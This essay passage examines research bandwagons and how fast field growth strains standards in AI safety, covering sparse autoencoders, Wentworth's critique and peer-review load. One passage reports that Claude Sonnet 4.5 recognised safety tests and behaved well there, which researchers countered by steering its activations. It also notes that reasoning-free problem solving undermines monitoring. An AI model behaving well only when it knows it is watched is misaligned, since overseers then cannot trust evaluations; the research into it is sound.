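Yet the bandwagon led to useful treatments. Imatinib, approved in 2001, transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia by blocking the protein that an oncogene produces. A bandwagon can form around a good idea, and how quickly people join is a poor guide to whether the idea is good. Cancer research may be especially prone to bandwagons. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (2025) repeats a remark by the biologist John Cairns that the field's theories have followed whichever branch of biology was fashionable.

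Fujimura's study covers one case, so it can't show how often a theory packaged with standard tools starts a bandwagon, or how many such packages attracted nobody. Fujimura leaves this question to later comparisons. The mechanism is easy to look for elsewhere, though, for example in interpretability, which some people regard as AI safety's bandwagon.

### Races for the best problems

When newcomers crowd into the same few problems, they may also do poor work on them. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A researcher who spends longer on a structure produces a better one, but risks another team publishing first. The most important structures attract the most teams, so in Hill and Stein's model researchers rush them the most.

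Structural biology suits this test because its researchers deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting how many citations it would receive, based on facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

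Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins were just harder to work with, but adjusting for measures of difficulty barely changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to cover a wide variety of structures. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in journal articles, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories. The quality gap between their high-potential structures and the rest was smaller than at other laboratories, whereas it should have been just as large if difficulty were the explanation. In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several sciences expected to work faster and run fewer checks when a project's description made it sound more competitive.

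Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but each new solution typically required a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3–6.6 billion in total since 1971, or $1.5–8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost of each one.

The study compares problems within one science and doesn't follow a science through an influx. If newcomers spread out over many problems, they might cause few extra races. If they head for the problems everybody considers most important, as the model predicts, a growing field will do its most hurried work on those problems, where care matters most.

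Losing a race also hurts less than many scientists fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that the winners got more attention, but that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own. Crowded problems can therefore support more people than they would if only the winner were rewarded.

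### The cost of changing direction

Researchers who leave a crowded problem, or join a promising one, may find that their work has less influence afterwards. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, May 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured how far researchers' papers and patents departed from their earlier work. According to Nature Asia (2025), they examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015. The further researchers moved, the harder it was for them to publish the new paper, the fewer citations it received and the less likely it was to be among the most cited 5%. Patents showed a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reports that the penalty applied almost everywhere in science.

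Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change direction, and their next papers might have done poorly even if they had stayed. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a partial check, because it gave successful researchers a reason to move too. Papers on COVID-19 received a lot of attention on average, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject received much less. So demand for a subject can make it worth entering even though outsiders remain at a disadvantage.

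In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, thought the timing of rewards might explain some of the result, and wanted more attention to the benefits of moving. Citations could well miss some of those benefits. A physicist who brings a useful technique into biology may write a little-cited first paper and still save the biologists years of work.

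The penalty gives a field that recruits experienced people from elsewhere reason to expect a slow start, and perhaps to pay them while they learn. It also makes a bad distribution of researchers across problems harder to correct. Researchers who followed the crowd into a popular area and spent five years there have become specialists in its methods, so leaving now would set them back more than choosing a different area at the start would have.

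### Dividing people between two lines of research

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered how many people should work on the most promising approach. If every scientist chose the approach most likely to succeed, nobody would be working on the alternative if that approach failed. Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want credit may distribute themselves better, because someone who joins a less popular approach shares the credit with fewer people. Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which defends the custom of giving credit only to whoever succeeds first. Strevens thought this custom was sensible because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

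Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two lines of research that succeed or fail independently. With n people, the first line succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)). These probabilities can never exceed 60% and 30%, and each additional person raises them by less than the one before. A line that succeeds earns a fixed reward, which its members share equally.

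People will move between the lines until the expected share is the same in both. If n people are in the first line, this happens when

0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) / n = 0.3(1 − e^(−(100−n)/20)) / (100 − n)

The solution is about 72 people in the first line and 28 in the second. But the best split for the field as a whole is the one that gives the highest chance that at least one line succeeds. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two lines' probabilities of success, and it is highest when the number of people in the first line is n = 50 + 10 ln 3.5, or about 62.

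| People in first line | People in second line | First line succeeds | Second line succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 55.1% | 27.5% | 67.4% |
| 62 | 38 | 57.3% | 25.5% | 68.2% |
| 72 | 28 | 58.4% | 22.6% | 67.8% |
| 93 | 7 | 59.4% | 8.9% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |

When the reward is shared, ten too many people join the first line because each considers their own share, much of which comes at the expense of colleagues. The 72nd person in the first line can expect 0.8% of a reward but raises the chance of any success by only 0.06 percentage points. In the second line, the same person would raise it by 0.15 points. The field still loses only 0.4 points in total, because both lines already have enough people that moving a few makes little difference.

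The loss becomes much larger if success in the first line brings a greater reward for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. Suppose the reward is twice as large, perhaps because journals and employers find the subject more exciting. About 93 people then choose that line, and the chance of any success drops to 63.0%. If everyone chooses it, the chance drops to 59.6%. Fujimura's beginners had a similar incentive, since oncogene research offered quick papers and good jobs whether or not it led to a cure.

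Mistaken estimates can do even more damage. If everyone misjudges which line is better, so that the one they favor has a ceiling of 30% and the other 60%, the 72–28 split gives a 61.2% chance of success instead of the possible 68.2%. If all 100 people are in the wrong line, the chance is 29.8%. The pivot penalty makes such mistakes last longer, because people who discover their mistake may still prefer to stay where they are.

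The model also treats lines of research as independent, but two lines that depend on the same false idea will fail together, so a field gains less from spreading people between them than the table shows. It treats researchers as interchangeable too, though someone with the right background may add far more to one line than to the other.

In the example, a funder could get the best split of researchers by making success in the second line worth about 35% more than success in the first. This works only if the funder knows roughly how promising each line is. In a young field, the funder may have learned this from the same people who are crowding into the first line.

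## What AI safety's newcomers have chosen to work on

The language model that picked out 2,328 safety papers from the three main machine-learning conferences also assigned each one a topic. About nine in ten have appeared since 2024, so the totals for each topic mostly show what people chose after the field became crowded, when most authors were probably new to it.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
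|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as their developers intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Study inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it can misbehave | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
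| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watch a model in use for signs of trouble | 53 | 2.3% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of ideal agents | 27 | 1.2% |
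| Seven smaller topics | | 98 | 4.2% |

In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest topic, but robustness research didn't shrink. All the safety topics together had only 114 papers before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came out in 2023 or later. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew from almost nothing, probably because earlier models could do little that was dangerous.

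*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 dated events, shows a longer-term move away from theory. Foundational theory and broad strategy account for 67% of its events for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026. The first period contains only nine events, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

By the same history's count, preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Those on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, rose from 69 to 657. (The match with the 657 conference papers is a coincidence.) RLHF grew about seven times as fast as interpretability, which people usually call the fashionable topic. Companies adopted RLHF as a standard way to make chatbots useful, and many people who publish on alignment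 training may be improving products without much interest in safety.

### What the conferences miss

Some topics look small at conferences because the people who work on them publish elsewhere. AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, are both far more prominent in blog posts and technical reports. Only five conference papers are about model organisms.

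Conferences also favour new methods that beat old ones, so their papers may reflect researchers' enthusiasm for a method better than their disappointment with it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a popular method did badly. They posted the results online as informal "snippets" because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes short updates that it asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

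Fellowship project lists show what mentors want newcomers to do. Garg gathered the lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) in December 2026 for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* and tagged each project by theme. Garg had been applying for fellowships and regards each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next researchers should learn.

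The projects on offer include subjects that hardly appear at the conferences. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, while the conference count found only three papers on biological risks. Comparing the percentages directly would be misleading, because SPAR gives a project several labels. For example, a Berkeley project to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts is labeled as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

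Newcomers differ from established AI safety researchers more in subject than in method. By one estimate, more than 80% of full-time technical researchers in the field run experiments on models instead of doing mathematics, and so do most fellowship teams.

### How sparse autoencoders work

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the method that disappointed Google DeepMind's team, dominated mechanistic interpretability for a time. At each stage of processing text, a language model represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap.

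An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It turns the activations x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σhᵢ

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the originals. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the SAE for using many entries of h at once. Each column of D is a direction, usually called a feature, that may correspond to a concept. *Methodological disaster zone* compares the full set of columns to a dictionary. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. Instead, a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and guesses what the feature means.

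Suppose a model stores three concepts in only two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Activations of (−1, 1.73) could represent two units of the second concept, or one unit of the first, three of the second and one of the third, because the three directions add up to zero. The SAE's penalty is 2λ for the simpler description and 5λ for the other, so the penalty favors the simpler one. The formula doesn't show whether the model itself uses the simpler description.

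### Why so many people took them up

The method became available to beginners quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, lists an interim report on using SAEs from December 2022 and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* from 5 October 2023. Nanda published an open-source replication 18 days later. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, and SAE-VIS, a tool for displaying them, followed in March 2024. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs trained on its open models, so newcomers could study features without paying to train their own SAEs.

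Anyone could also measure how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed, and try to improve both. With such clear targets, a student with a modest computer could produce a result in a few months, which made SAE research "doable", the term Fujimura used for oncogene research. The work was also easy to connect to a large goal, because a complete dictionary of a model's concepts might reveal whether the model was lying.

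Established teams were equally keen on SAEs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Nanda (2025) recalled in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of that year on SAEs. For the first half it tried to improve what Nanda called "pretty mediocre metrics", and Nanda doubts it learned much from this.

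### The negative results

One problem was that an SAE could score well on the usual metrics without finding anything of interest. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs trained on real models at reconstructing activations and on automated ratings of how interpretable their features were.

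Averages could also mislead. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the standard score gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose that 90% of features are easy to interpret, and that the other 10%, which nobody understands, are active ten times as often. The average score would be high, but the features nobody understands would account for more than half of all activity.

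The Google DeepMind team therefore chose the practical task of detecting whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field, which takes a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with tricks for getting round a model's rules, and tested them on 3,850 others that included new tricks.

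The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a few meaningful features to carry over better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes also did worse on an SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE loses useful information.

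SAEs did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as harmless prompts that ended differently from harmful ones. Cleaning the data may have given the linear probe a slight advantage. One critic objected that the experiment tested whether a judgment based on a few concepts carries over to new cases, rather than testing SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case no dictionary of concepts would contain it.

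Smith and colleagues said their own results weren't enough to make them change direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML in 2025, found that SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had "over-invested" in it.

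Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2026, but with smaller ambitions. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. There is less support for the hope that SAEs could produce a complete dictionary of a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term effort to break models down into interpretable parts, and now concentrated on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

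### Whether it was a bandwagon

Researchers took up SAEs fast enough for it to count as a bandwagon. Nobody seems to have published a count of SAE papers alone, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says SAEs were the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half.

It is harder to establish whether they did so because others had. Trying SAEs was sensible in late 2023, when they might still have transformed the field. Other people's work also made each new project easier by providing free tools and ready-made SAEs. Someone who joined for that reason did join because others had, but the choice was still reasonable.

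The delay in checking is more suspicious. Few researchers compared SAEs with standard alternatives when SAEs were most popular, although linear probes were old, familiar and needed little compute. A team could have run much of Google DeepMind's comparison in early 2024. Researchers kept improving SAEs for a year or more without testing whether the improvements were useful, which is easier when everyone else is doing the same.

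Still, some of the method's most committed users checked it themselves and announced their change of direction about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Money doesn't appear to have kept researchers on the same work the way it did in oncogene research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces only about $1 million in itemized grants to interpretability, though that figure excludes what companies spent on their own teams.

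Researchers therefore seem to have followed one another into work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and corrected the excess fairly quickly. The leading enthusiasts were established researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the influx didn't start the trend. Newcomers probably enlarged it by learning whatever their mentors were excited about. Records of when individual researchers took up and dropped SAEs would show whether newcomers stayed longer than their mentors, as they may have if they knew no other method.

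Researchers can also follow the crowd by leaving a topic. agarriga complained in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* of meeting people who said SAEs didn't work and implied that everyone should move on. Smith and colleagues had instead recommended more research on why SAEs fail, and praised a recent variant that fixed some known faults.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

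John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, thinks AI safety's problem goes deeper than any one research fashion. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows even if it has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He produces some small results, feels encouraged, gets more funding and stays, though in Wentworth's view he hasn't helped with any problem that matters.

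Repeated selection of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose equal numbers of people start on hard and easy problems, and each year funders renew only those who have results. If 80% of the people on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones have results each year, then after two years 64% of the first group and 4% of the second remain. The easy problems now have 16 times as many people, even if nobody preferred them at the start.

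Wentworth adds that many people never really start on the hard problems. They notice one, can't see how to approach it, and switch to a simpler version that they can justify afterwards. Company incentives also contribute, since an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will favour safety researchers whose views permit it. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science undergraduates. Wentworth thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and proposes recruiting people at that level and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

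Wentworth acknowledges that the selection model would produce the same crowding even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The case against the field therefore depends on a separate claim about which problems are crucial, for which Wentworth cites Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expects that AI systems will at some point become much more capable across the board, and that the methods that had kept them safe will then stop working. If so, experiments on current models may reveal little about the models that matter most.

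The topic counts can't settle this. Agent foundations has only 27 papers, but theorists publish little at machine-learning conferences. Alice's problem and Bob's would probably both be classified as scalable oversight, so the counts don't capture the distinction Wentworth cares about. Theory may also have declined for another reason. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pioneered agent foundations and then came close to declaring defeat, which convinced many people that any similar approach was doomed.

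### Replies to Wentworth

One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth condemns is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had held up as a model, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and defended both SAEs and debate.

Tractable work can produce something useful even when the original hope fails. While looking for a use for SAEs, researchers found that linear probes detect harmful requests well, and Smith and colleagues think probes could monitor advanced models using little compute. Neuronpedia, launched to speed up SAE research, now hosts a demonstration of a newer method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde, who had helped write SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs,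 went on to describe the newer method with Lindsey in *Circuits Updates* in October (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026).

Better models have also let researchers study some previously speculative problems by experiment. Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests, but had recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they could largely stop the model from recognizing tests, and then examine its behaviour again. Theorists had long worried that an AI system might behave well only when observed, but Nanda says nobody could have studied this properly a year earlier.

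This is the best reply, because it concerns one of the problems that pessimists considered hard. It doesn't refute Soares, who worries about systems that don't exist yet. Lindsey's update even includes a mild version of that worry. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a safety method that relies on reading the reasoning may become less reliable with each generation.

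The founders may also be mistaken about which problems are hard, or about how to approach them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, hacks and intuition, and that progress in alignment would probably come the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's disappointing results partly support this view. But one would also expect such results if the institute was working on a problem that is both crucial and very hard.

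To help separate these views, a study could follow newcomers from their first project and record when they changed subject, what they had produced, and whether a funder had turned them down. If Alice's departure is typical, people working on hard problems should leave more often than equally able colleagues on easier ones. If the flinch matters more, few newcomers should start on hard problems. A funder could test the selection model directly by randomly assigning newcomers to three-year or six-month grants. If short grants drive people away from hard problems, more of those given three-year grants should still be working on them after three years.

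Neither study would show whether more people should work on the hard problems. To test that, researchers could rerun safety methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, on each later generation. Wentworth's critics should expect most methods to need only modest repairs. Soares's view implies that the methods could work for several generations and then fail together, so a run of successes would be weaker evidence than it seems.

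### Attempts to steer newcomers

Some organizations have tried to widen the choice of research agendas. In 2022 the London company Conjecture started Refine, an incubator for researchers who would develop agendas radically different from existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed many more approaches, but that mentors and feedback were concentrated around a few. Newcomers could get help at once by adopting a mentor's idea, but had nobody to ask about an unusual idea of their own.

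Refine ran for a single cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* explains that doing it properly would have taken more effort, and that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. A later outside assessment concluded that Refine had probably not achieved its goals. One small cohort can't show that having each fellow develop a new agenda is hopeless, but it suggests why the approach is rare. A mentor can reuse much less of what they teach when five fellows work on five new agendas than when all five work on one.

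AFFINE, a more recent effort, brought people together for an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a schedule of peer tutoring, individual sessions with mentors and arguments at whiteboards. The retrospective appeared a month after the first seminar, too soon to know whether any participants would still be working on those difficulties a year later.

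Funders have more leverage, because they can pay specialists who already have the necessary skills. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* credits ARIA, a British government research agency, with about $74 million in grants. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software does what it should. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that invited people from fields such as complexity theory and economics to work on alignment. Both programmes reach experts whom student clubs would miss. This is close to what Wentworth recommends, though the programmes draw on more than physics.

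Other grant calls further encourage the experimental work newcomers were already doing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people studying the safety of models with downloadable weights. Suggested topics included making such models safer to release and forecasting risks. Theorists have little use for training credits, so the grant favours experiments whatever the topic.

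There is no evidence yet that these calls changed what people work on in the long run. Mentors can steer newcomers faster by changing the projects they offer. Arthur Conmy, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the negative results on SAEs, now works at Anthropic. On his MATS page, *Arthur Conmy*, he invites fellows to test interpretability methods on safety problems and compare the methods with simpler baselines.

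## How standards of evidence change when reviewers are scarce

A standard of evidence is a shared rule for what counts as an adequate result. A field can hold newcomers to its standards only if somebody has time to check their work, so it helps to make checking easier. The phage group found a way to do this in 1944, just before it began to grow.

### Seven viruses and one bacterium

Phage researchers used to work with whichever virus and bacterium they had to hand. One laboratory might find that infected cells burst after 20 minutes and another that they took 40, and both could be right, because the time depends on the virus, the strain of bacterium, the nutrients and the temperature. In what became known as the phage treaty, Delbrück persuaded others in the field to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and to grow them on one strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in nutrient broth at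 37 °C. According to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, the T phages let researchers compare results between laboratories.

A beginner could learn the standard conditions on the summer course, go home and repeat a published experiment. Because the materials were the same, a different result was probably due to a mistake or a discovery. Other members could judge the work without knowing or trusting the person who did it.

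The agreement also limited what the group was likely to notice. All seven phages kill the cells they infect, whereas some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for generations. Delbrück doubted for years that this happened, but André Lwoff, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, demonstrated it around 1950 with a different bacterium. People who worked only with the T phages would never have come across evidence that Delbrück was wrong, though the agreement didn't cause his doubts.

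### Why experienced reviewers run short

Most research can't be standardized so easily, and fields rely on experienced people to read new work. A newcomer can submit a paper within months but usually needs years to become a good judge of other people's papers. Suppose that each member of a field submits p papers a year, that it takes L years to become an experienced reviewer, that nobody leaves, and that the field grows by a fraction g each year. The number of submissions per experienced reviewer is then

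p × (1 + g)^L

If each person submits one paper and L is five years, a field of constant size has one submission for each experienced reviewer. A field that grows by 18% a year, as submissions to NeurIPS did between 2020 and 2025, has 2.3 submissions for each experienced reviewer. A field that grows by 40% a year, as the staff of AI safety's dedicated organizations did after 2022, has 5.4.

Steady growth keeps the burden on reviewers high but doesn't increase it. The burden increases when growth speeds up or when each researcher writes more papers.

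Reviewers with too much to read look for things they can check quickly, such as a table showing that the new method beats older ones, or the presence of a theorem. These features may accompany good work at first, but authors soon learn to include them whether or not the work is good. Authors racing rivals, like the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied, also submit more work that needs careful checking.

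In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized four habits in machine-learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what had produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. As an example of the second habit, some researchers credited a new network design with gains that came from tuning the settings more carefully.

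Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that growth was partly to blame, because it increased the number of papers per reviewer and reduced the share of experienced reviewers. An inexperienced reviewer might demand a novel design or be fooled by an irrelevant theorem. An experienced but overworked reviewer might rely on a mental checklist and reward formulaic papers.

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt speculated that a shortage of experienced reviewers was one cause of bad habits in machine learning papers, such as naming techniques after human abilities. Their evidence was thin, because they chose their examples by hand, largely from established researchers' papers, and didn't measure whether the habits had become more common. Some of the habits were also old. In 1976, when the field was small, Drew McDermott mocked AI researchers for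 giving simple programs names like "understand".

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested whether separate committees would accept the same papers. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version as program chairs in 2021, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random, assigned each one twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers at random into two committees. The committees, which didn't know there was a second copy, disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

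Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7% would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2a(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate). The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a wide margin. They agreed mostly on rejections. Both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about an even chance of being accepted by the other, as in 2014.

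Many of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the responsible chairs about the disagreements, the chairs said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become more arbitrary between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, although submissions had grown more than fivefold and many researchers believed it had. But the 2014 experiment was small, and given the sampling error in both, the true rate of disagreement could have fallen by ten percentage points or risen by four. Submissions also fell slightly, from 9,467 in 2020 to 9,122 in 2021, so the second experiment took place during a pause in growth, when reviewers had had some chance to catch up.

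*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers the years since then, although less directly. Huang fitted a statistical model to the public review scores of ICLR, another of the three main machine-learning conferences, and used it to simulate a second committee for each paper. Submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, but the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable trend. One version of the analysis showed disagreement rising by 0.6 points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. The model also made reviewing look more consistent than it had been in the 2021 experiment.

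All of these studies measure whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. If every reviewer started to accept papers for having a big table of results, agreement would go up while standards went down. Testing accuracy requires papers with known faults. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight deliberate weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reviews noticed two on average. No machine-learning conference seems to have run such a test before and after a period of rapid growth, so the claim that growth has lowered standards is plausible but unproven.

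### Enough reviewers, but not enough experience

The conferences have found people to review the very large number of papers they receive. The figures in the last three rows below come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR (2026) and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of the 2026 ICML conference. Area chairs weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision.

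| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | Over 8,000 | About 1.1 | 708 | 12.9 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.1 | | |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1.4 | 1,728 | 14.3 |

NeurIPS had about as many submissions per reviewer in 2025 as in 2021, but recruiting enough people to maintain that ratio meant accepting less experienced ones. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that they had accepted more self-nominated area chairs, so more area chairs were new to the job. Even experienced reviewers struggled with new topics, because the communities of experts on those topics were still forming.

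ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers in one year by requiring authors to review. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the rule didn't cover area chairs, whose number rose by only 32% while submissions rose by 60%. The average number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 in 2024 to 14.1 in 2025.

NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than the year before, and ICLR is likely to receive more than 60,000 for 2027, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, NeurIPS 2026 needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing, three-quarters of it on papers it rejected.

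AI safety is probably shorter of experienced reviewers than machine learning as a whole. The three main conferences now accept about ten times as many safety papers as in 2023, compared with 1.8 times as many machine-learning papers overall. Today's experienced safety reviewers would have been writing their own papers around 2023, when the field was much smaller. Reviewers from neighbouring subjects can judge much of this work, particularly on robustness and alignment training, but they are less likely to know, for example, why safety researchers stopped believing in an earlier version of a paper's idea.

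ICLR has responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, an author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule with reviewers as inconsistent as those in the NeurIPS experiments, and it blocked 3.6% of papers. The newest authors made up about 29% of all authors but led 76% of the blocked papers, which were about as good as the papers that got through. The rule selected papers poorly because it was based on authors' past acceptances, which came from the same noisy reviews.

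Arbuzov and colleagues propose that authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, and that only the finalists get full reviews. In their simulation, this process took little more than half the time and accepted more of the best papers. The result depends on people judging a paper's summary as reliably as a reviewer judges the whole paper, and nobody has measured whether they can. A summary also leaves out most of the evidence, so a paper with an exciting claim and a flawed experiment could become a finalist instead of a sound one.

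### Benchmarks in place of expert judgment

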